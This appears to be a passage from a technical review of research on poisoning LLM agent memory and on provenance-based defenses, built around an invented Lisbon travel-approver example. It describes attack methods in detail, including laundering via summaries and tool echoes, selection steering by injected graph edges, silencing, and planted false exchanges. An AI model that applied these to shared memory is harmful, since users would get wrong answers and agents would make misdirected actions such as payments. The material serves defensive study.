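| Version | Task success | Exact decisions | Poisoning attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MAP-Graph | 94.96% | 72.70% | 0% |
| Without the trust product | 87.37% | 56.44% | 0% |
| Without the check before actions | 69.44% | 42.63% | 34.89% |
| Labels on each record, but no ancestry | 74.67% | 46.41% | 36.44% |
| No provenance at all | 67.89% | 41.89% | 29.33% |

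Ranking by the trust product alone gave no measurable protection against poisoning. Without the check before actions, more attacks succeeded than with no provenance. The protection came from the firm rule that bad ancestry blocks a risky action, while the graded score mainly improved other decisions.

The benchmark also supplies every trust label, so MAP-Graph only has to carry a poisoned page's label forward through summaries. The results therefore show that ancestry is worth tracking once the sources are labelled, but they leave open who would label them and how.

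### The lower of two scores

A memory system could estimate a source's reliability from how it words a claim, but attackers can exploit this by writing confidently. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) tested a memory that keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates these probabilities with every new claim. An LLM rated each claim's reliability from its wording, giving confident statements more weight than hedged ones. False claims in an authoritative style got an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones.

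Singh's remedy is to cap the score by the channel through which the claim arrived:

reliability = min(provenance trust, content trust)

Wording can then lower a claim's reliability but never raise it above the limit for its channel. In a simulation, four trusted claims established the true value, and an attacker repeated a false one through a channel with a limit of 0.2. The table gives the share of 400 trials in which the memory ended up believing the false value:

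| Method | 1 false claim | 3 false claims | 10 false claims | 50 false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of all claims | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliability from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lower of provenance and wording | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The defense held for channel limits up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55, and the update rule explains why. With two candidate values, a claim with reliability r multiplies the odds of the value it names by r/(1 − r). At r = 0.2, that factor is one quarter, so each false claim makes the value it names less likely.

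Applied literally, the same arithmetic could let an attacker discredit a correct answer by endorsing it. Suppose four messages, each with a reliability of 0.9, correctly name Marta Reyes as approver, and the only other candidate is João Pinto. If the two were equally likely at first, the odds are now 6,561 to 1 for Reyes. Each low-trust message that also names Reyes divides those odds by four, so an attacker could put Pinto ahead by sending seven of them.

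More candidates cause the opposite problem. With six candidates, the factor at r = 0.2 becomes 5 × 0.2/0.8 = 1.25, so repeating a false value begins to help it. An attacker can add candidates just by naming them. Singh's flood repeated one false value, so it tested neither attack. Ignoring low-trust claims, instead of counting them as evidence against what they assert, would prevent both.

Singh's tests assumed that each source had the correct provenance limit. When the attacker sent false claims through a trusted tool, the claims took on the tool's high limit and the attack succeeded every time. The attack failed again only when the simulation traced the claims back to their untrusted origin. Singh says the defense requires this tracing but did not implement it.

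### How memories launder their sources

Passing a claim through a trusted tool is a form of laundering, which makes untrusted content look trusted without anyone having checked it. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, identifies three channels for it. In the Lisbon example they would work like this:

- **Self-summary.** The agent reads a web page that names a false approver and writes the name into its own notes. The notes look like the agent's work, and the link to the page is gone.
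- **Trusted-tool echo.** The company's document search returns a file that an outsider uploaded. The memory records the search tool as the source.
- **Invented corroboration.** The attacker plants several documents that name the same person, and the memory mistakes them for a consensus.

Self-summary needs no skill from the attacker, because memory software does it routinely. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLMs the instructions that systems such as Mem0, Graphiti and Letta use to decide what to save. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations in which the same claim came either from the user or from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as a tool or the assistant. In 48 of 49 combinations of model and instructions, the LLM saved at least one unauthorised claim in a form that made it look more authoritative than its source allowed.

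On average, 17.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority, and 24.0% did with the instructions adapted from Graphiti. The models left most of these claims out of memory, which made the rates much lower. About two thirds of the claims they kept gained authority.

An agent can't reliably recover a memory's source once it is lost. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, models given a memory with no source attached took the requested action 50.3% of the time when it was unauthorised and 49.4% when it was authorised. Naming the source in the memory's text reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. A separate label stating what the memory could be used for cut them to 5.8%, and using both the label and the named source cut them to 2.7%.

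### What Louck proved

Louck calls a defense malleable if an attacker can raise an item's authority by transforming it, without the consent of anyone trusted. The alternative is origin-bound authority, in which a monitor outside the LLM records the channel each item came through when it enters memory. Nothing the LLM later writes can change that label. Anything made from untrusted content is also untrusted, including the output of a trusted tool that receives untrusted input.

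The main result is a separation theorem with three parts:

1. Any defense that decides from an item's text, or from a derivation link that rewriting can break, will in some situation let untrusted content cause a consequential action such as a payment.
2. Without a label fixed at the time of writing, such a situation can always arise in the model.
3. Origin-bound labels prevent it, provided that untrusted content gains authority only through at least two independent trusted parties or the user's fresh approval of the specific action.

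A program checked these statements by exhaustive search in a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. For the third part, it checked all 3,270 reachable states. Louck also gives an argument that extends the third part to memories of any size. The program checked the argument's main step, but the claim that this step doesn't depend on the number of slots or sessions rests on reasoning by hand.

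The theorem assumes that the monitor labels every channel correctly. This is fairly easy for a web page but harder in a shared office assistant, where Louck's threat model treats another user's message as untrusted. The monitor must determine whose messages count as instructions for which action. If an attacker controls an office manager's account, the monitor will accept a false approver from that account.

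### The laundering benchmark

Louck then tested several kinds of defense on eight LLMs. The attacker wanted a consequential action, such as a payment to the wrong account.

| Basis for trusting an item | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84% | 68% |
| Content trust score | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage (derivation links) | 0% | 47% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% |

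Content scores stopped every direct attack but were no better than no defense once the attacker laundered the content. Lineage resisted invented corroboration because the planted documents were still linked to their untrusted source, but it did not stop summaries or tool echoes.

The competing methods in this benchmark are simplified stand-ins. The content rule approves an action if any supporting item looks harmless or if two items agree. Louck presents this as the approach of SuperLocalMemory, but Bhardwaj's system scores writers, so the 68% figure does not measure it. The lineage rule trusts an item whenever its history is unclear. In a smaller test on three LLMs, Louck reversed that default, and the success rate of attacks by summary fell from 78% to 0%. But tool echoes still succeeded 74% of the time, and the stricter rule blocked every legitimate action with an unclear history.

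The 0% for origin-bound authority follows almost directly from the design, since the monitor had correct labels and did not act on content labelled untrusted. It is more informative that the monitor authorised every legitimate action with proper support, as the undefended agent did. The defense also worked on top of Mem0, which rewrites what it stores. Attacks there succeeded in 50% of runs without the defense and in none with it, while 95 of 96 legitimate actions went through either way.

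None of this prevents wrong answers. Origin-bound authority controls actions, and Louck reports that untrusted memories still biased what agents said. If an employee asks who approves Lisbon travel, the agent could still give the false name, ideally with a note about its source. ShadowMerge's success rate counted wrong answers, so much of that rate might remain under this defense.

### Two independent trusted parties

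A memory that never acted on outside information would be safe but not very useful. In Louck's main cross-model study, task success fell from 96% to 77% when nothing could raise the authority of untrusted content. Requiring two trusted parties is a way to let such content gain authority. The parties must have separate identities, belong to separate organisations or administrative units, and not draw on the same underlying data. These conditions rule out two copies of a web page but allow a company's supplier register and a bank's confirmation service.

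On three LLMs, Louck tested what happens when an attacker controls some of these parties:

| Compromised parties | Confirmations required | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% |
| Two that share a data source, if the monitor doesn't check for this | 2 | 67% |
| Two that share a data source, if the monitor checks | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent ones | 2 | 67% |
| Two independent ones | 3 | 0% |

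The monitor therefore needs to know which parties depend on each other. If the Lisbon office's travel system and staff directory both copy from the same personnel database, they count as one party, and someone must have recorded that dependence. Many everyday facts may not have two independent sources. In that case the system asks the user to confirm the action once, and its security depends on whether the user checks before clicking. Louck leaves open how often this would happen.

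### A minimum for each claim

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, apply a similar rule to individual claims. Their firewall sorts sources into six levels. From lowest to highest, they are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, confirmed by the user, and system. For a claim q in a stored memory,

authority(q) ≤ min authority(o), over all sources o that support q

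The only exception is a recorded approval for the same user, target and type of action. Before a tool call, the firewall finds the memories behind details such as the recipient or web address and uses the lowest authority level among them. Reading requires only external authority, but purchases, messages and password changes require the user's confirmation.

In one set of 30 attacks and 12 legitimate actions, 93% of attacks succeeded without a defense. The firewall stopped all of them and allowed all 12 legitimate actions. Like Louck's benchmark, this test assumed correct labels. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmation labels, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Missing labels were safer than forged ones because the firewall treats them as untrusted. When a fifth of the provenance labels were missing, no attack succeeded, but the firewall allowed only 81% of legitimate actions.

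Applying the minimum to each claim matters because a single conversation mixes many sources. Zhan and colleagues also tried giving every memory the lowest authority in the conversation it came from. Unauthorised actions fell to 5.1%, but so did authorised ones, since nearly every conversation included some tool output. Labelling each claim separately kept authorised actions at 53.9%.

Someone or something must then decide which source supports which claim. Zhan and colleagues used an LLM for this, and in a full test its labels reduced unauthorised actions from 59 of 350 to none, with no loss of authorised ones. The LLM labelled 98.7% of 4,453 memories correctly and gave too much authority to 0.6% (about 27). They didn't test attackers who write text to mislead the labelling model.

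*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter proposal that doesn't rely on an LLM for this step. It also gives derived memory the lowest authority among its inputs, a principle from a computer security policy Kenneth Biba described in 1977. But it treats the LLM as an untrusted input, because hidden instructions can steer what the LLM writes. In a graph memory where an LLM extracts every relation, all relations would stay at the lowest level until the owner approved them. Hu and colleagues have not yet built the system, so its burden on users is unknown.

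Their design also covers sources that later turn out to be bad. Each source has a counter that goes up when the owner revokes it, and each derived memory stores the counter values from when the agent wrote it. If a value is out of date, the memory loses its authority. SuperLocalMemory doesn't update its saved trust scores in this way.

### Why adding up trust fails

TrustRank adds up the trust that reaches a node. Suppose a summary draws on a company policy with a trust of 0.8 and a stranger's web page with a trust of 0.1, and neither links to anything else. With α = 0.15, the summary scores 0.85 × (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.77. If the false approver's name came from the web page, it now has nearly as much trust as the policy. Even without the policy, a summary of five such pages would score 0.43, more than four times the score of any one page.

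Under the minimum rule, the summary of the policy and the web page scores 0.1, and so does the summary of the five pages. If each claim had its own score, any claim in the first summary that came only from the policy could keep its 0.8.

Adding trust scores makes sense for independent sources, but one bad input can make a whole summary wrong. A derived item should therefore never score above its least trusted input unless an independent source confirms it. If a false approver appears in a chat message, in a summary of that chat and in a wiki page copied from the summary, all three records should have the chat message's score.

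The random-walk equation can't ensure that a derived relation is trusted no more than its least trusted source, because it only adds and divides scores. A memory system could use the walk to find relevant relations, then follow each one's derivation links separately and cap its trust at the lowest value found. The cap offers no protection if an attacker misleads the agent using only authentic records, because the high trust scores of those records are correct.

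## What happens when trusted starting points are built into a memory's own ranking?

An attacker can mislead an agent without writing anything false, by changing which authentic records the agent reads. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, call this selection steering. One defense they tested, adapted from TrustRank, restarts the retrieval walk partly at nodes the user wrote. It made retrieval much worse, with or without an attack. A narrower rule, which limits where each writer's edges count, prevented nearly all of the attack's damage with no measurable downside on the same data.

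### Steering with authentic records

Suppose an office memory ranks records with a random walk, as HippoRAG 2 does, and holds three true records:

- Marta Reyes approves travel for the Lisbon office.
- Inês Costa approves travel for the Madrid office.
- The Lisbon office is on the third floor.

An employee asks who approves travel for Lisbon. The walk restarts at two query entities, "Lisbon office" and "travel approval", and each record has an edge to the ones it mentions. With α = 0.5, the Lisbon travel record scores 0.17 and the other two score 0.08 each.

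An attacker now adds one edge, with three times the normal weight, between "Lisbon office" and the Madrid record. The Madrid record rises to 0.18 and the Lisbon record falls to 0.11. If the agent reads only the top record, it sees Inês Costa's name. A careful model might notice that the record is about Madrid, but it no longer has the right one to hand. (The example is invented, and its scores come from solving the random-walk equation.)

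Checking where each record came from doesn't help, because every record the agent reads is genuine. Even Louck's origin-bound authority would let the agent act on them. Fei and colleagues gave an agent a tool that adds transfers to a test ledger, and asked it questions whose answers named the recipient. The attacker's edges misdirected 22 of the 499 transfers that the agent got right without them, and a check on the records permitted all 22. When several agents shared a memory, one compromised agent misdirected 14 of 132 transfers.

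These attackers wrote edges directly, which some memories allow. Graphiti, for example, has a function that adds a relation without any source text. An attacker who can only write text has a harder time, but can still add edges to HippoRAG 2, which builds them from text. On 200 questions, such an attacker made 8 of the agent's 140 correct answers wrong. In six of those eight cases, the agent read none of the attacker's passages.

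### When an added edge changes the selection

The attack works by diverting score that the query entities would have passed elsewhere. If a writer ties a record w to the query entities, w captures roughly

κ = (1 − α) Σ π(s) W / (W + str(s))

- The sum covers the query entities s that the writer ties to w.
- π(s) is the score of s before the write.
- W is the weight of the added edge.
- str(s) is the total weight of the edges that s already had.

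The flip condition compares this captured score with the distance w has to climb:

κ > π(last) − π(w)

Here "last" is the lowest-scoring record the agent still reads, such as the fifth of five. If the captured score exceeds the gap, w enters the selection. In one example from the paper, the captured score is 0.00079 and the gap is 0.00076, so w enters. In the Lisbon example, the captured score is 0.5 × 0.33 × 3/5 = 0.10 and the gap is 0.08, so w enters again.

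An operator can compute both sides of the condition from the graph before anyone attacks it. To test the condition's predictions, Fei and colleagues built a graph from 1,000 questions in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require linking facts from several passages. Before running the attack, they stored a cryptographic hash of their predictions for 732 target records, so any later change would be detectable.

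| Weight of the added edges | Predicted share of selections that flip | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.2% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 61.3% | 63.8% |
| 16 | 79.4% | 84.7% |
| 120 | 91.0% | 94.4% |

When one selection that flipped is compared with one that didn't, the flipped one has the higher ratio of captured score to gap about 99% of the time (an AUC of 0.99). The forecasts are slightly low because the walk can leave w and come back, which adds 4–20% to the captured score. Most of the flips the forecasts missed had a ratio between 0.75 and 1.

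A flip doesn't always produce a wrong answer, since the right record may still be selected alongside the new one. In a separate test, Fei and colleagues looked at 1,688 cases in which the agent had answered correctly before the attack. None of the 316 cases below the threshold led to a harmful answer, while 8.1% of those above it did. The condition is therefore very good at finding selections that an attacker can change, but much less informative about which changes lead to harmful answers.

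### Half the restarts go to trusted nodes

The TrustRank-style defense changes the restart distribution r. Half of the restart weight stays on the query entities, and the other half goes to nodes written by the victim, the user whose agent the attacker wants to mislead.

Fei and colleagues tested the defense on LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations between two speakers. They treated one speaker as the victim and the other as the attacker, and the memory held what both had said. They used 665 questions and measured recall@5, the share of the records needed for an answer that appear among the five retrieved. Without an attack, the defense reduced recall@5 from 0.395 to 0.212.

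Building trusted starting points into the ranking didn't help under attack either. In the record-targeted attack, which ties the query entities to a record of the attacker's choice, the right record stayed in the top five on 26.6% of questions with the defense and 50.5% without it. Five other attacks gave similar results, and even under the mildest of them the figures were 31.3% and 58.9%. Most of the loss in accuracy must therefore come from the defense itself.

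The Lisbon example shows two separate failures:

| Situation | Lisbon travel record | Madrid travel record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary restarts, no attack | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary restarts, attacker adds the edge | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Half the restarts at the victim's records, attacker adds the edge | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Half the restarts at the victim's records, no attack, but a colleague wrote the Lisbon travel record | 0.13 | 0.19 |

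In the third row, the victim wrote all three records, which is the best case for the defense, and the attack still works. The walk still crosses the harmful edge from "Lisbon office". Moving restarts away from the query entities reduces what the edge captures, from 0.10 to 0.075. But it also brings the records' scores closer together, so the gap shrinks from 0.083 to 0.063.

In the last row there is no attack, and the Lisbon record ranks lower only because the victim didn't write it. People often ask a shared memory about things they don't know, which someone else usually wrote down. In a two-person conversation, for example, many answers are in what the other person said.

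The two systems also use trust differently. Gyöngyi and colleagues computed TrustRank once for the whole web, independently of any search, and proposed using the scores to choose pages for inspection or to correct a search engine's ranking. The memory version uses trust during the search for relevant records, where it replaces half of the question's influence on where the walk restarts. The walk can therefore restart from records that the victim wrote about lunch even when the question is about travel.

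### Suspicion lands on the victim

Fei and colleagues also tested a provenance gate, a form of distrust propagation that starts from suspect edges and drops the records near them. It did even worse. Under the record-targeted attack, the right record stayed in the top five on 16.9% of questions with the gate, compared with 50.1% without it in the same run.

The gate fails because the attacker chooses where the suspect edges go. In the Lisbon example, the added edge joins "Lisbon office" to the Madrid record. A gate that drops every record within one link of either end would drop all three records, including the right one, even though the attacker wrote none of them.

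A gate that reached two links from each suspect edge also lowered answer accuracy more than the attack itself did. An LLM reading from the undefended memory answered 30.3% of LoCoMo questions correctly without an attack and 27.8% under the record-targeted attack. With the gate, accuracy under attack fell to 12.5%.

An attacker could exploit this to hide a record from an agent with such a gate by attaching an obviously suspicious edge next to it. Distrust on the web avoids this problem by travelling backward, from a bad page to pages whose owners chose to link to it. In the memory, however, neither "Lisbon office" nor the Madrid record created the edge between them.

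### Who controls an edge

TrustRank and the memory defense use the same equation but assume different things about who can change P, the table of step probabilities. On the web, a page's author controls only that page's outgoing links, so a spammer has to get a trusted page to link to the farm.

A writer to a graph memory often faces no such obstacle, because nobody owns entities such as "Lisbon office" and any writer can attach an edge to them. When someone asks about Lisbon, the walk restarts at these entities, so the attacker can draw score from where it is highest. In the leak formula for link farms, λ was the score that reached the farm through links from honest pages, and honest authors kept it small by linking carefully. Here the attacker sets λ by choosing the edge's weight.

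Selection steering sends the score to one of the victim's own records, which would pass any inspection. A link farm has to attract visitors to the spammer's site, so a search engine can at least look for sites whose scores rise too much.

### The own-records rule

Fei and colleagues' alternative restores the web's restriction. When the agent answers one user's question, another writer's edges count only if they connect to one of that writer's own records. The memory still stores every write, and the user's own edges count as before.

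In the Lisbon example, the attacker's edge runs from "Lisbon office" to a record that the attacker didn't write, so the walk ignores it and the scores return to 0.17 and 0.08. If a colleague wrote the Lisbon travel record, its edges to "Lisbon office" and "travel approval" still count, because they touch the colleague's own record. Unlike the TrustRank-style restart, this rule keeps other people's records reachable.

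The LoCoMo results were close to those of an ideal filter that knows which edges are malicious and deletes only those:

| Defense | Recall@5 without an attack | Right record in the top five under the record-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 50.5% |
| TrustRank-style restart | 0.212 | 26.6% |
| Own-records rule | 0.396 | 58.8% |
| Deleting exactly the malicious edges | 0.395 | 59.1% |

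The rule gave the same 58.8% under all six attacks. Ignoring everything the other speaker had added to the graph lowered recall@5 by 6.4 points in the main run, whereas the rule did not measurably lower it. Recall also stayed at 0.396 when the team split the other speaker's sessions among more writers, for a total of four or six parties.

Filtering edges isn't enough if the attacker writes text, because HippoRAG 2 also gives restart weight to passages that resemble the question, and an attacker's passages can shift that weight. When only edges were filtered, an attacker who wrote 20 passages per query entity changed the selection on 62.0% of 200 questions without any of the attacker's passages appearing in it, up from 26.5% with no defense. Fei and colleagues therefore extended the rule so that a passage's similarity score stays on that passage and only the user's own passages determine the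 restart weights of the query entities. These unseen changes then fell to 8.0%, and none of them removed the right passage.

### What the bound guarantees

For personalised PageRank, Fei and colleagues also proved a limit on what a writer can do under the rule. If the restart weights don't change, then

total change in scores ≤ (2/α)(a + a′)

The left side adds up the size of the change at every node outside the writer's control. On the right, a and a′ are the combined scores, before and after the write, of the writer's own records that it attached edges to.

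The proof compares two walks, one on the graph before the write and one after. Both can take identical steps until one enters the writer's records, because every changed edge that still counts touches those records. The chance that a walk enters them is at most their score divided by α, since a walk that enters them stops there with probability α. A writer therefore can't change the ranking much if walks rarely reach their records.

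With α = 0.5, the constant is 4, so if an attacker's new records end up with a combined score of 0.01, the scores elsewhere can change by at most 0.04 in total. That is far more than the gap of 0.00076 in the paper's example, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the top five stay the same. In tests with 5 to 80 attacker records, the typical change was about 5% of the bound and the largest about 10%. These tests are better evidence for the rule than the bound is.

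The bound also applies to each writer separately. An attacker with a hundred accounts has a hundred writers' worth of influence unless the operator can tell that one person owns them all, so Sybil defenses would still be necessary.

### Silencing

One attack still works, in which a writer creates thousands of records that mention the victim's query entities. Each mention adds an edge that touches the writer's own record, so it counts under the rule. "Lisbon office" then divides its score among the new records as well, and almost nothing reaches the Lisbon travel record.

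Each new record gets such a small share that it doesn't enter the top five either. A walk that enters a new record can only step back to a query entity. The attacker can't choose what the agent reads instead, because the selection falls back to records that score some other way, such as by closely matching the question's wording. Fei and colleagues call this silencing.

An operator can calculate the attack's worst effect in advance by running the walk as if the query entities passed on no score. On LoCoMo, this calculation predicted that the right record would drop out of the top five on 9.7% of queries. An attacker who tied thousands of records to every query entity, more than the whole conversation contained, removed the right record on exactly those queries. In three quarters of those cases, something the attacker had said earlier entered the top five, which a check on the records could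 detect. The right record dropped out without this detectable sign on only 2.4% of all queries.

An attacker that searched for the best entities to attach its records to for each query came closer to the limit. Using at most 1,024 records, it removed the right record without being detected on up to 9.5% of queries.

Fei and colleagues proved that silencing is possible under any filter that leaves a writer's records connected at full weight to the entities they mention. They suggested, but did not test, a cap on the total weight that one writer can attach to an entity. The cap would also affect a colleague who has honestly written hundreds of notes about the Lisbon office.

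### Which memories are exposed

Selection steering isn't limited to random walks. Fei and colleagues examined ten ranking methods in five systems and found five of them exposed. A method is exposed if added edges can bring a new record into the list of candidates, or if they can raise a record's score without a fixed limit. It is closed if the text alone determines the candidates and any bonus for connections is too small to matter. The team classified each method from its code and then tested it:

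| System | Ranking method | Exposed? | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | Personalised PageRank | Yes | 35–94% of selections flipped, depending on the weight added |
| HippoRAG 2 | Text similarity, if it finds no query entity | No | No change |
| Graphiti | Combined text rankings (default) | No | 0 of 135 selections changed |
| Graphiti | Distance from a chosen node | No | 0 of 430 selections changed |
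| Graphiti | Number of mentions | Yes | The right fact left the top ten on 83% of susceptible questions |
| Mem0 | Text similarity | No | No change |
| Mem0 | Graph search | Yes | The right relation left the candidates on 50% of queries after 100 additions |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | Summaries of clusters | Yes | At least 94% of entities changed cluster above the predicted threshold, at most 4% below it |
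| Microsoft GraphRAG | Number of relations citing a passage | Yes | One added relation brought in a wrong passage on 63% of queries |
| LightRAG, another graph retrieval system | Passages linked to matching entities | No | 0 of 36 selections changed |

Graphiti's distance ranking shows that relying on the graph doesn't by itself make a method vulnerable. Its candidates come from text search alone. On 392 of the 430 questions, every candidate was already one link from the chosen node, normally the user, so extra links couldn't bring any of them closer.

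Other memories also rank by a random walk. *AtomMem* (2026) describes a walk that restarts at the facts most relevant to the question, and Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MemORAI*, rank conversation turns with a weighted PageRank. Fei and colleagues tested neither, but both would probably be vulnerable if several parties could add edges to their graphs.

The clustering attack works through ordinary conversation. In one LoCoMo dialogue, a speaker called Sam said, "Apparently Prius and cabin go hand in hand now." Graphiti extracted a relation from this, and the Prius moved from a cluster of 60 entities to a cluster of three. When the other speaker, Evan, asked about his car, the agent received the wrong summary. Three such remarks moved half of the targeted entities. But answers to 748 questions did not get measurably worse, perhaps because accuracy was only about 11% to begin with.

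The own-records rule lowers retrieval accuracy in this setting when there is no attack. A Graphiti relation joins two entities directly and doesn't end at its writer's record, so the rule excludes other people's relations when it forms a user's clusters. Without an attack, the agent received the right entity's cluster on 84.5% of questions with no defense and 71.0% with the rule. Under attack by three remarks, the figure fell to 53.1% with no defense and stayed at 71.0% with the rule. A memory that gives each relation its own node might avoid some of this loss, but Fei and colleagues didn't test that design.

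### Repeating a fact, or contradicting it

Graphiti's mention count caused the most harm. Submitting an exact copy of an existing fact adds one to its count, so an attacker can promote true but irrelevant facts by repeating them. The test was limited to the 162 of 430 questions on which ten repetitions would push out the right fact. The agent had answered 66 of these correctly, and 70% of those answers became wrong, compared with 2% after harmless writes. Counting a repetition only if it came from the user or the fact's original writer reduced the damage to one answer.

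The hosted version has since changed. In March 2026, Zep described this ranking as counting mentions across all episodes (the messages and documents it takes in). By late November, Zep counted only mentions in episodes that the application lists, so an attacker's repetitions would now matter only if they were in those episodes. The ranking was always optional, and the default is one of the closed methods.

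An attacker can also contradict correct facts. Graphiti marks a fact as no longer valid when a new message contradicts it, whoever sent the message. For 158 of 187 targets, one contradicting message was enough to invalidate the correct fact. When the application searched only valid facts, 64% of the agent's previously correct answers became wrong, even after a check removed every fact the attacker had supported. A-MemGuard, the consensus defense, prevented none of these 42 errors and introduced errors in nine answers that had been correct without an attack.

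Zep's *Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning* explains that deleting an attacker's message leaves the older fact it replaced marked invalid, so an operator must restore that fact separately. Zep's main protections are a separate graph for each user and a recommended review of anything written to a shared graph. These prevent one user from steering another's private memory, but an agent may still write text from a stranger's web page into the user's own graph.

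Under the own-records rule, an expiry counts only if the user or the fact's original writer caused it. Combined with the same check on records, this rule left one wrong answer. But if João Pinto's own message recorded him as the Lisbon approver, a colleague who correctly reports that he was replaced can't make that fact expire for other users.

### How far the result reaches

Fei and colleagues tested one adaptation of TrustRank, with half the restart weight on everything the victim had written. They didn't try a smaller share, which would leave more weight on the question. They chose the starting nodes by who wrote them, without the expert vetting used in TrustRank. Starting from a short list of vetted policies might give different results, although the harmful edges would remain in the graph.

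The test also concerns only retrieval, so it doesn't cover a memory that finds relevant records with an ordinary walk and then checks a separate trust score before acting on a relation. That score could be computed in advance, independently of any question, from the graph of writers, records and relations described earlier. Selection steering would still threaten retrieval, so such a memory would also need something like the own-records rule.

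The rule doesn't check whether a record is true. If an attacker writes that a third person approves travel for Lisbon, the edge from that record to "Lisbon office" touches the attacker's own record and counts in full. The attacker in ShadowMerge did this with one ordinary message.

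## What does a trust score cost when an untrusted source is right?

Suppose the Lisbon office's approved policy still names João Pinto as travel approver, and the only record that correctly names Marta Reyes is an email from an outside travel agency. A defense that makes the agent prefer the policy will make its answer wrong. How often this happens depends partly on what the memory does with a trust score once it has one. Each of the common uses has its own way of failing:

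| Use of the score | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Add it to relevance | A small weight changes nothing, and a large one shuts out untrusted records. |
| Multiply relevance by it | A score near zero shuts out a record however relevant it is. |
| Drop records below a cut-off | Good and bad records may fall on the same side. |
| Show it to the LLM | The LLM still reads the false record and may believe it. |
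| Limit how many untrusted records the LLM reads | The attacker's records may take all the permitted places. |

MAP-Graph multiplies a source's trust score by its similarity to the question. If a policy has a trust of 0.8 and an email 0.2, the email must be more than four times as similar to the question to rank higher. Similarity can't exceed 1, so the email can't outrank the policy once the policy's similarity reaches 0.25. TrustPropRAG adds trust and similarity instead, but at the best setting Li and Chen found, a source with a trust of 0.1 and perfect similarity still ranks below one with a trust of 0.9 and no similarity.

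### Plain false statements in a screened memory

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measures these losses most directly. It tests Aegis, an open-source agent memory that Karunanidhi built, though most of the results are unflattering to Aegis.

The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answer to each question in about 50 chat sessions. Aegis stored every exchange as a separate memory, and an LLM answered from the 15 highest-ranked memories. Accuracy on 120 questions was 0.850.

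For each question, another LLM then wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in ordinary language. In one exchange, the assistant tells a user who has 20 Spotify playlists that they have 15. The planted text contained no instructions, and nobody tuned it against the search method. These 360 exchanges made up 1.2% of the corpus and cut accuracy to 0.300. A planted exchange ranked first for every question.

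Aegis screens everything before storing it. With its LLM classifier on, the screen detected up to 83.2% of the hidden instructions in a standard prompt-injection test, but it rejected none of the 360 false statements. Karunanidhi argues that better screening wouldn't help much, because a false statement about the number of playlists looks just like a true one. A filter would need another source for the correct number to tell them apart.

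### The margin calculation

That leaves the ranking to keep false statements away from the LLM. Leaving out some smaller terms, Aegis ranks memories by

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

Trust depends on the channel. It is 0.7 for the user's own conversations, 0.5 for unknown channels, and 0 for untrusted ones such as web pages and other agents. If an untrusted memory is more similar to the question than a trusted one, the trusted one still ranks higher as long as the difference in similarity is below

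margin = 0.7 × wₜ / wₛ

With the default weights, wₜ = 0.15 and wₛ = 0.60, the margin is 0.175. The planted exchanges reused the wording of the questions, which made them 0.32 more similar to the questions than the genuine evidence was. Because this exceeded the margin, the default weights had almost no effect, and the agent got only two more questions right than with no trust weighting.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the margin to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 0.475, and a planted exchange ranked first on only 2% of questions. But every untrusted memory in this test was false, so the trust label gave away which ones to ignore. Two further tests removed that advantage:

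| Contents of the memory | Accuracy without trust weighting | Accuracy with the higher weight |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text is the only untrusted content | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| Planted text, but most untrusted content is harmless | 0.3167 | 0.7000 |
| No planted text, but the needed evidence is untrusted | 0.8583 | 0.0417 |

In the second row, about 94% of the untrusted content was harmless, and the higher weight still worked. But the 0.7000 overstates how well it worked. None of the harmless untrusted exchanges contained an answer, so ranking them lower also reduced irrelevant content.

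The last row shows the same problem as the travel agency's email, on a large scale. Correct answers fell from 103 to 5 out of 120 because none of the evidence reached the LLM on any question. The LLM usually replied that it didn't know, which is better than repeating false information but still leaves the memory almost useless.

The higher weight also suppressed honest untrusted evidence more than it suppressed planted text. Planted text still filled 8.8% of what the LLM read in the first test, while untrusted evidence filled none of it in the last test. The attacker wrote text to match the question, but an honest source usually doesn't know what anyone will ask.

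Karunanidhi concludes that no weight is usable in this formula, which goes a little beyond the evidence because the study tried only two. But stopping this attack requires a margin above 0.32, and any trusted memory whose similarity is within 0.32 of the untrusted evidence's would then outrank it. With about 250 exchanges stored per question, enough trusted memories probably fall within that range to fill all 15 places. A different embedding model might spread the similarities out more.

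Karunanidhi made all the evidence untrusted to find the worst case, and expects the loss to shrink in proportion to the share of answers that exist only in untrusted records. If that share is a tenth, the agent would lose about a tenth of its answerable questions. The share could be large when several people write to the same memory. Fei and colleagues used two-person conversations, in which a TrustRank-style restart nearly halved recall. More than half of one speaker's questions needed something the other had said, and blocking the other's writes lowered recall by 17.9 points.

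### A cap instead of a penalty

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many places untrusted records can take, while also reserving some places for them so that they never disappear altogether. If two of the 15 places were reserved for untrusted records, the travel agency's email could take one of them no matter how many trusted records ranked above it.

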